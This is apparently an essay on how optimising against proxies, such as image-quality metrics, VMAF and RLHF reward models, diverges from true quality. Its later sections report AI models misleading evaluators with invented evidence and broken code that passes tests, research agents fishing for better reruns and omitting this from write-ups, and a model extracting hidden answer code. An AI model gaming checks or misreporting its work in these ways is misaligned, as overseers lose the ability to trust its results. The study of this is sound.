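where P(x|y) is the probability that the original was x, given the reconstruction y. The constant c can be any positive number, and d₀ can be any function of the original, much like the harmless constant for each prompt in RLHF. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, show that a distortion measure of this form makes a given code optimal. Their result covers the whole path from encoder through a noisy channel to decoder, so it also requires a suitable cost for using the channel. It holds for discrete signals if the encoder and decoder preserve all the information that the channel carries, apart from some degenerate cases.

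Suppose a device transmits random bits and gets each one right with probability 0.9. Then −log₂ P(x|y) is 0.15 for a correct bit and 3.32 for a wrong one. Subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 3.17 turns these values into 0 and 1, so the device is optimal under a measure that counts wrong bits, which is one of Shannon's examples.

If another device gets 90 per cent of the bits wrong, the formula assigns a distortion of 1 to a correct bit and 0 to a wrong one, and the device is optimal under that measure. We therefore can't judge a code by whether it is optimal unless we know the measure. Accordingly, Gastpar and colleagues describe code design as finding the code that best matches the desired measure.

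Inferring a distortion measure from behaviour requires assuming that the behaviour is optimal. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) applies Sims's method, which relies on this assumption, to both people and neural networks. If people confuse two images because they aren't paying attention, the method still assigns that error a low distortion.

### Inferring rewards from what people do

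Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from a person's actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a central difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

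Preferences are harder to infer because people don't always act in their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. We can observe only the actions. Someone who eats dessert every night may like dessert and act on it, but they may also hate dessert and always do the opposite of what they want, or have no preference and eat it from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

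Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to infer preferences, because the simplest explanations include useless ones like pure habit. They also argue that reversing both the true reward and the true planner gives an explanation about as simple as the truth, since it only adds two minus signs. This argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and what counts as reasonable is an open problem. They conclude that a system can infer preferences only with assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

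The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters tend to choose the answer they value more, and that they slip more often when the two answers are close in value. The model would fit the data equally well if one reversed the sign of every score and assumed that raters tend to choose the worse answer. That assumption is implausible, but raters could plausibly make systematic mistakes of a milder kind. If they favour confident answers, they may value confidence, or they may be missing errors that confident wording hides. Their choices would look the same in either case.

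In a same-or-different test, the experimenter can tell when someone has made a mistake, but when raters choose between two answers, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. A developer who tells raters to check the facts before judging the style makes part of that decision before collecting any comparisons.

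## What happens when a measure becomes the training target

Developers can use a perceptual metric or a reward model for assessment or for training. In assessment, they use it to rank existing pictures or answers. In training, an optimiser adjusts a system until its outputs score well on the measure. Developers usually validate a measure for assessment, by checking how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of examples, and then use it for training.

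Suppose a reward model ranks answers exactly as people would, except that it gives the top score to one bad answer in every 1,000. A random pair of answers includes one of these about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the model's ranking matches people's on at least 99.8 per cent of pairs. If a developer generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is 1 per cent. With 1,000 answers, it is 63 per cent. Training can do worse than selection because it can make a rare type of answer common, or produce a type that was never in the validation data.

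Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested 17 image metrics as optimization targets in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They started from random noise or a JPEG copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels to improve each metric's score against the original. The score improved greatly for every metric, but many of the final pictures looked worse than the starting one.

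The metrics that failed give many different pictures the same internal description, so an optimiser can match the original's description with a picture that looks nothing like it. Metrics that give every picture a different description did recover the original. Squared error passes this test trivially, because it is zero only for an exact copy. Passing therefore doesn't make a metric a good guide when an exact copy isn't possible.

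### Codecs trained on MS-SSIM

By 2019 several developers of learned codecs were training on MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several levels of detail. They cited their high MS-SSIM scores as evidence that they had beaten older formats. *Human Perceptual Evaluations for Image Compression* (Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha, 2019) tested this claim with human judges. It compared two learned codecs trained on MS-SSIM with two engineered ones, JPEG 2000 and BPG, on 143 pictures at four bit rates. Online workers saw the original and two reconstructions, with a magnifier and no time limit, and chose the reconstruction more similar to the original. Five workers judged each of the 3,432 pairs.

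On the Kodak photographs, a standard test set, one of the learned codecs had the highest MS-SSIM at every bit rate, but people clearly preferred BPG. In one example, lettering that was clear in the BPG and JPEG 2000 versions was hard to read in both learned versions. MS-SSIM still had some value as an objective. With BPG left out, people preferred the same learned codec at low bit rates, even though JPEG 2000 had less squared error.

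In *Deep Perceptual Compression* (2019), the same three researchers added a fifth codec, their own. The codec with the highest MS-SSIM ranked fourth of the five in their human study. *Perceptual Quality Study on Deep Learning based Image Compression* (Cheng, Akyazi and colleagues, 2019), however, reports that a learned codec optimised for MS-SSIM came close to the best engineered codecs in a controlled viewing test of six compression methods on high-resolution pictures.

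None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training objective, because the codecs also differ in design. They do show that an MS-SSIM score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the codec was trained on MS-SSIM, as the learned codecs were, unlike BPG.

### Eleven metrics as training objectives

Ding and colleagues took ten of their 17 metrics, added mean absolute error, and used each of these 11 measures to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small pictures and compressing images. To isolate the effect of the objective, they gave all the networks within a task the same design and the same initial training on mean absolute error, and varied only the measure used in the second stage of training.

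They then showed people the original picture with two networks' versions of it and asked which version had better quality. The 20 test pictures gave 4,400 pairs, and at least five of the 25 participants judged each pair.

The optimisation itself worked. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the networks trained on the others. But no metric gave the best results on every task, and many did worse than mean absolute error, the simplest of the 11. MS-SSIM predicts people's ratings in the standard databases far better than mean absolute error does, but as a training objective it gave no statistically significant improvement in any of the four tasks. LPIPS and DISTS, a related metric that tolerates swapping one patch of grass for another, did best at everything except removing noise.

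The damage in the pictures often matched a gap in the metric:

| Metric | Feature of the metric | Damage after training on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FSIM, VSI and GMSD | Rely heavily on how sharply brightness changes | False ripples around edges |
| GMSD | Also ignores the brightness level itself | Pictures too dark |
| MAD | Compares only simple statistics of the picture | White dots |
| VIF | Can rate a picture above its original | Exaggerated contrast |

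The theory of omitted attributes would predict this, though here nobody had listed the omissions beforehand. White dots and exaggerated contrast were rare in the databases researchers had used to validate the metrics, so validation revealed little of the problem.

GMSD's scores have a correlation of about 0.95 with people's ratings in LIVE, a standard database of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. But on pictures from the newly trained networks, it agreed with people only 42 per cent of the time for noise removal and 45 per cent for blur removal, which is worse than chance. Its pooling stage is also flawed, because it measures how much the error varies across the picture, so a picture with severe but uniform damage gets a perfect score.

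Ding and colleagues note that the particular distortions depend on choices such as the network design and the starting point. With different choices, they might have gotten ripples instead of dots.

### Netflix's VMAF

Netflix developed VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) to predict how viewers would rate compressed film and television. VMAF calculates several simpler measures, including VIF, and combines them using a model fitted to viewers' ratings. Netflix released it publicly, and other companies began to use it to compare and tune their codecs.

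Developers then found that sharpening a video or increasing its contrast could raise its VMAF score. *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), a Netflix memo, traces this to VMAF's component measures. One of them, VIF, estimates how much of the original's detail survives, but its value also rises with contrast. Compression normally weakens contrast, so the value stays below 1, but a picture with 1.5 times the original's contrast gets a value above 1. A second component behaves similarly. Moderate enhancement can please viewers, but VMAF scores kept rising after the enhancement became excessive.

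Netflix's remedy was VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which stops both components from giving credit for extra contrast. Li gives scores for a single video frame, without the usual cap at 100:

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast redistributed | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with an encoder tuned to VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

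The tuned encoder scores almost 10 points higher than the other encoder on VMAF but almost 6 points lower on VMAF NEG, another version of the same measure.

Li also tested both versions on two sets of compressed video that viewers had rated, and the correlation with the ratings hardly changed. He presents this as evidence that the correction does no harm, but it also means that nobody could have found the flaw by checking VMAF against those ratings, because the sets contained only compressed and rescaled video.

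VMAF NEG penalises sharpening even when viewers would like the result, so it isn't simply a more accurate VMAF. It suits codec comparisons but may not help someone trying to please an audience. It can also be exploited. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin, 2022) cites an earlier study in which processing before compression inflated both VMAF and VMAF NEG scores.

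Their own experiment covered newer metrics. They trained small networks to alter pictures before JPEG compression so that a chosen metric would rise, and 531 people compared the results with ordinary JPEGs. LPIPS rated the altered picture better in 90.0 per cent of cases, while people preferred it in 32.2 per cent. For VIF the figures were 76.3 and 1.3 per cent. The percentages rest on only a few pictures, but the scores rose across nearly all of a 1,500-picture test set. LPIPS did well as a training objective for Ding and colleagues, but an optimiser that changed pictures in a different way could still exploit it.

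Netflix released a new version of VMAF in June 2026. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at low bit rates the old version tended to favour a higher resolution with more compression damage, which could annoy viewers, partly because one component was less sensitive to visible blocks than to lost detail. Netflix used VMAF to choose the resolution for each bit rate, so this bias could affect what its customers saw without anyone trying to exploit the metric. According to thenote.app's summary, *VMAF v1*, the rule against enhancement gains is now on by default.

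### A random network as an objective

In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether metrics that assess image quality better also make better training objectives. They built six metrics that use the same formula, modelled on DISTS, but different neural networks. Five of the networks had been trained to recognise images. The sixth used the VGG-16 architecture with random parameters and feature weights.

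They compared the metrics with human ratings in four databases, and the random metric came last in all four. They also used each metric to train SwinIR, a network that enlarges small pictures by a factor of four. Each version trained for 100,000 steps on mean absolute error, then for 400,000 steps on one of four objectives: the metric alone, or the metric combined with mean absolute error, an adversarial loss, or both.

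An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained alongside the main network to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The main network's loss is lower when the discriminator classifies its output as real.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored the pictures with other automatic metrics and used no human raters. They averaged four metrics that don't use the original picture, because a metric that compares with the original might give higher scores to networks trained on a similar metric. On this scale, the real high-resolution pictures average 64.4, and the output of a network trained only on mean absolute error averages 52.0.

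| Network inside the metric | Metric alone | Metric with adversarial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, trained | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| VGG-16, random | 57.99 | 55.71 |
| Swin Transformer | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| ConvNeXt | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| CLIP-ViT | 42.04 | 61.99 |

The random metric was the second-best of the six objectives when used alone. It scored above ResNet-50 with all four judges and above CLIP-ViT with three. Training with CLIP-ViT made the network perform worse than it would have without it.

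A random network can be useful for training because its features still change when the picture changes, so the distance shrinks as the output approaches the original. Its arbitrary weights matter more when the distance is used to judge which of two different kinds of damage is worse. I think this is why the results for assessment and training differ, but it doesn't explain why the ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT metrics, which use the same formula, did worse.

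Discriminators are helpful in training but can be poor measures of quality. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues built quality metrics from discriminator features, the results were consistently worse than with features from a network trained to recognise objects. Ding and colleagues had found that a discriminator's score had a correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings in LIVE.

The result needs a test with human viewers before anyone relies on it. On one of the four measures used to judge the pictures, some of the adversarially trained networks scored 67.9, slightly more than the 67.5 for the genuine pictures, so that measure may also miss some flaws. The experiment also covers only one network and one task.

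### Reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models by varying how hard they optimised. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the outputs with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score was still high, an effect called overoptimisation.

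For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

gold score = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL

where KL is the divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 (in natural units), and by 55 it has disappeared.

Larger language models gained less from the optimisation than smaller ones, but they overoptimised by a similar amount and peaked at a similar KL divergence. So in this experiment, optimising a more capable model against a given proxy was about as risky as optimising a less capable one.

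Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and the same formula fitted well. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

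These studies left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards among the answers, and p the share of answers relevant to the prompt. The limit has two parts. A model that moves only K from its starting point can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the model can't do better than picking the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

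If p is 0.01, then 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3σ, and 300,000 allow 4.2σ. The largest useful KL divergence rises from about 2.6 to 8.7. Going beyond that can't raise the limit on the gain, and risks moving the model towards answers that score well only on the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, growth with √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to M. Growth with log M explained 99.0 per cent, so slow growth is well supported, but the experiment couldn't distinguish √log M from log M for that proxy.

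The theory also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about others. But the proxies in the experiment scored answers to prompts that were not in their training data, so they must have generalised. The formula may therefore fit for a reason other than the one in the proof. Aouad and colleagues leave two tests to future work: using human preferences, and using the proxy to train a model instead of to select answers.

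A test of behaviour can also become a worse measure when it is used as a training target. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test placed the model in the dilemmas itself, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

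The first of these results can occur without any flaw in the scoring. The model may really have behaved better on cases like the test, but after that training the score was much weaker evidence than before of how the model behaved elsewhere.

### Which remedies help

Requiring two judges to agree, as in VLIC, works if the judges make different mistakes. VMAF combines several measures, but it could still be exploited because two of them gave higher scores to pictures with extra contrast. Siniukov and colleagues found that DISTS didn't detect pictures altered to improve their LPIPS scores, possibly because the two metrics are built alike. The best detectors were SSIM and squared error, which are worse at predicting human ratings. A second judge can therefore help catch exploitation even if it would be a poor training objective on its own.

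Siniukov and colleagues also expect that someone could train a network to raise all the metrics at once. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on reward models by Eisenstein and others, "Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking", whose title is its conclusion.

Limiting the drift from the starting model has firmer support, but the size of the limit matters more than how it is imposed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. In their setup, a developer could have done as well by stopping at the same distance without a penalty. The right distance is harder to find, because the formula of Aouad and colleagues shows how the budget should grow with the data but depends on p, an idealised quantity that a developer can't look up. In experiments, researchers find the peak by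 checking the gold score, which with real users would mean asking people.

Unlike a fixed metric, the discriminator in an adversarial loss keeps learning, so it can learn to detect new artefacts that the main network starts to produce. In the 2025 study, adding an adversarial loss lifted all five trained metrics to about 62 and nearly erased the differences between them. The random metric got worse, so the adversarial loss seems to need a reasonable metric beside it. It can also be unstable. With one type of discriminator, quality collapsed when the adversarial loss had too much weight. A discriminator of this kind also checks whether a picture looks genuine, so a picture can pass without matching its original.

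New human tests are the most direct remedy, because people judge the outputs that the optimiser produced. But they take a lot of work. Ding and colleagues needed at least 22,000 judgements to compare 11 metrics on 20 pictures, and another round of training can make the results out of date.

More comparisons may still be worth collecting despite the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because their theorem assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without any information about the rewards. It doesn't cover developers who ask people about the answers that currently score highest, which is where an overrated answer would do the most damage.

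## Outputs that look right but are wrong

Human viewers in a test can easily spot ripples and white dots in a picture, but other errors look like genuine detail. These errors are a side effect of how codec designers get rid of blur, which is to let decoders fill in detail that the compressed file doesn't contain.

### Why squared error blurs

Suppose a codec has few bits left for a patch of grass, and the decoder can tell from the file only that one pixel is equally likely to be 0 (shadow) or 200 (a bright blade). To minimise squared error, the decoder picks the average, 100, even though the original pixel was certainly not 100. The expected squared error is 100², or 10,000. When the decoder does this everywhere, the blades merge into a flat patch. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) says that optimising distortion alone at low bit rates often gives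 blurry, overly smooth pictures.

The decoder could instead pick 0 or 200 at random. The patch would then have sharp light and dark detail, but often in the wrong places. Each pixel would be right half the time and off by 200 half the time, so the expected squared error is 20,000. The blur therefore has the lower expected squared error, whichever a viewer would prefer.

Codec designers responded by adding a second criterion, realism, which is how closely the statistics of the outputs match those of genuine signals, whether or not each output matches its original. Audio engineers had already done something similar. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) points out that in AAC, the successor to MP3, the decoder can add high-frequency noise that matches the original's power at those frequencies but not its waveform.

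### The Blau–Michaeli formulation

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a second limit to Shannon's definition of rate:

R(D, P) = minimum of I(X; X̂), over all codecs with average Δ(X, X̂) ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, and I is their mutual information. Δ is the distortion measure, which Shannon wrote as ρ, and D is the highest average distortion allowed. The realism term uses a divergence d to compare the probability distribution of originals, p_X, with that of reconstructions, p_X̂. The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and P is the largest value allowed. With no limit on d, the definition reduces to Shannon's. When P = 0, the reconstructions as a group must have the same distribution as the originals.

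A codec can meet a limit on distortion or a limit on realism while failing the other badly. A decoder that ignores the file and returns a random genuine photograph has perfect realism and very high distortion. For the reverse case, suppose a tenth of the symbols in a message are 1s and the rest are 0s. A decoder that receives no bits makes the fewest errors by always returning 0. It is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but its output is unrealistic because it contains no 1s. In a realistic output, a tenth of the symbols would be 1s, and since the decoder would have to place them at random, it would be wrong 18 per cent of the time.

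Blau and Michaeli prove that for nearly any distortion measure, including SSIM and distances between neural-network features, perfect realism requires extra bits or extra distortion at some distortion levels. A better perceptual metric can reduce this tradeoff but not remove it. In their experiment on handwritten digits, replacing squared error with a feature-based measure made the low-rate images look slightly better, but they were still blurrier and less varied than those from codecs trained for realism.

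### What realism costs

For squared error, Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism at most doubles the distortion at a given rate. Chen and Khisti describe a case where it exactly doubles. The whole sequence of reconstructed values must have the same distribution as a sequence of originals, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. The least possible distortion is then

2D(R)

where D(R) is the least distortion at rate R without any realism requirement. A codec can reach this limit with an ordinary encoder and a different decoder, one that draws at random from the originals the file could represent, in proportion to their probabilities. The random grass pixel is an example. The original and the decoder's draw are independent samples from the same distribution. Each has an average squared distance of D(R) from the mean, and the two add up.

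A weaker realism requirement adds less error. If each value only needs the right distribution on its own, a Gaussian component coded at 1 bit has an error of 0.268 times its variance, compared with 0.25 with no realism requirement and 0.5 when the requirement doubles the error. If the encoder and decoder share unlimited random numbers, whole sequences can have the right distribution at the same error of 0.268. A designer can also mix the blurred and random reconstructions. Halfway between them, the grass pixel would be 50 or 150, and the expected error would be 12,500, only a quarter more than the minimum.

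A realism constraint also changes which components get bits. Reverse water-filling gives no bits to components with little variance, but Chen and Khisti report that every component of a Gaussian source gets some when the constraint is active. This preserves faint detail that an ordinary codec would drop.

A realism constraint doesn't preserve a component that the distortion measure ignores. For component C in the earlier example, the decoder can meet the constraint by filling in made-up values with the right statistics. The squared error in C then rises from 16 to 32, and the reconstruction no longer shows that anything is missing.

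The divergence d stands in for people's judgement of what looks real. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that the theory introduces it as a "modelling assumption". Hamdi and colleagues object that a divergence describes a whole collection of outputs, whereas a person looks at single pictures. People quickly spot something wrong in one picture, but they couldn't tell the full range of natural pictures from random picks out of a very large fixed set. Hamdi and colleagues propose a critic that scores each output separately, and prove that satisfying it takes no shared random numbers unless the critic can examine impractically large batches.

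Liang and colleagues try to derive the divergence instead of assuming it. Their decoder may return any signal that counts as equivalent to the original, and a divergence term follows mathematically from that rule. Someone still has to decide which signals are equivalent, for example whether two pictures that differ by one digit of a phone number are.

### Miscompressions

When Blau and Michaeli compressed pictures of handwritten digits to 2 bits each, there were only four possible files for ten digits. Codecs trained for realism still produced clean, varied digits, but most were not the digit in the original. Codecs trained on squared error alone produced worse-looking pictures that were more accurate on average.

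Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, looked for such changes in photographs. They define a miscompression as a reconstruction error that changes the meaning of an image or a detail in it. Their test is whether a person asked to describe the relevant part would describe it differently. They inspected reconstructions of 552 images by eye and found miscompressions with all five learned codecs they tried. They then concentrated on two whose decoders generate convincing detail: HiFiC, trained with an adversarial loss, and CDC, a diffusion model. They sorted the errors into three categories:

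- **Amplitude:** brightness, colour or fine detail gets weaker or stronger. A car's brake lights go out, a church tower loses its cross, and people vanish from a park.
- **Geometry:** something shifts, turns or stretches. A French flag looks like graffiti on the wall behind it.
- **Shape:** outlines change. An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6, and green arrows on a traffic light become round lights, which usually permit driving in any direction.

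A separate flag marks errors in symbols, such as letters, road signs and wedding rings, because a tiny change can completely alter a symbol's meaning.

In one example, HiFiC reduced a picture from 4.1 megabytes to 159 kilobytes, and a number in it changed from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The new digits were clearly legible, and Google's text-recognition software also read the changed number. In a JPEG of almost the same size, the number was hard to read.

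Hofer and Böhme argue that the ugly JPEG is safer here because people can see from the damage that they shouldn't rely on the number, whereas they have no reason to doubt the clean false one. Chiang made a similar point about chatbots' invented facts. CDC's errors in text were less likely to mislead because it was more likely to destroy the text visibly.

Hofer and Böhme showed that miscompressions occur, but their study was exploratory and did not measure how often. They found that the errors commonly affect small details, and that pictures of a single large object on a plain background are less susceptible. Small details can matter a great deal. In the bystander's photograph that helped police identify a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the relevant part was 0.2 per cent of the pixels.

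An encoder could catch some of these errors because it has the original. It could decode its own file, run text recognition on both versions, and use more bits wherever the text differs. Comparing general descriptions of the two versions is less reliable. ChatGPT's description of the church tower no longer mentioned the cross after compression, but its description of a watch stayed the same even though the watch's lit display had gone dark.

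### When an unnoticed error does the damage

A perceptual codec works by placing errors where people won't notice them, but an assistant trained on people's approval fails when it does the same. Someone listening to music loses nothing by missing an error, because they only wanted to hear the music. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine will act on the answer, so a mistake is more dangerous if they don't notice it.

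Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and people approve every answer in which they find no mistake. If the mistakes are obvious and people catch 90 per cent of them, they approve 91 answers and act on 1 wrong one. If the mistakes are subtle and people catch only 20 per cent, they approve 98 answers and act on 8 wrong ones. Approval is higher in the second case, although accuracy is the same. Even an assistant with 15 subtle mistakes would get 97 approvals, so training on approval would reward it more than the one with 10 obvious mistakes.

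The codec and the assistant differ in how people use their output. A codec that hides its errors well also fails when someone uses the compressed photograph as evidence.

### Approval and correctness under RLHF

Training on raters' preferences can unintentionally reward the wrong thing. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and others, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. Optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

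*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. On a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly compares approval with correctness on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

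For the reading task, they trained one version of the model with a general reward model fitted to public votes on chatbot answers, and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. They had no large set of human judgements for programming. They noticed that people tended to check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

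They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had 10 minutes and could run the code. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
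| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase doesn't come from less careful checking either.

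On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but no evaluator thought it was correct.

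### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the reading experiment's code and found the experiment far less typical of RLHF than it had appeared. The reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but never the passage. The language model received only the beginning of the passage during training. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o classified this excerpt as insufficient to determine the answer.

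In such a setup, the language model can't learn to give correct answers, and the reward model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training can then reward only how persuasive an argument is, and accuracy, like component C, has a weight of zero.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

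Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models for the other two cases. In programming, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solution length, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

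*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, was published with a reply from Wen's team. They defended withholding the passage from the reward model as a way to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and wrote that cutting text short is common in training software.

The people in the study did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the reading results are weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They better support the narrower claim that when the judge can't check the facts, training can produce arguments that also persuade people who can check them. The programming result is stronger evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the reward there depended on whether the code worked, though only on two easy tests.

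### Overstated research results in 2026

Newer models also produce work that looks better than it is, though the cause is less clear. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new method for training language models. Their results were compared with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

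GPT-5.6 Sol's best result, after a correction for its slower training, was 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models' write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best result. If chance alone moves a score by about 1 point from run to run, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above average even when the method does nothing. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both models described their mechanisms in detail and barely acknowledged the existing work they relied on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

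Owen and Bye say the reruns were likely reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They don't attribute the reruns to RLHF, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of one training stage. It does show that hidden errors create extra work for the people who receive the results, because researchers had to check every result before they could use any of them.

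### Expert checking

One response to these problems is to use better judges. The answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task are reliable because groups of three to five people worked them out without a time limit. People can therefore find many of the errors that fool a reader in 3 minutes. Brandenburg's advice to tune audio encoders for expert listeners follows the same reasoning.

But Wen and colleagues consider this kind of judgement too expensive for large-scale training. Expert time is even scarcer for research. Few pieces of AI output will ever have readers as well prepared as the graders in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, who had worked on the same questions as the AI agents while writing two unpublished papers.

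Experts also miss some errors, and an optimiser trained on their approval can shift its errors to the kinds they miss. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers can be misled in the same way as their evaluators. AI tools that criticise an answer or break it into smaller steps could make experts faster, but by 2024 few researchers had tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

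### Objective tests

Another option is to reward correctness itself. Wen and colleagues tried this by training the same models on the known answers and on the full set of program tests. Correctness improved, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, nothing rewarded the model for its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A developer who looked only at approval could have rejected the more accurate model.

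Objective tests also have gaps. The models learned to pass two easy, objective program tests with broken code. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on software tasks because the score depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

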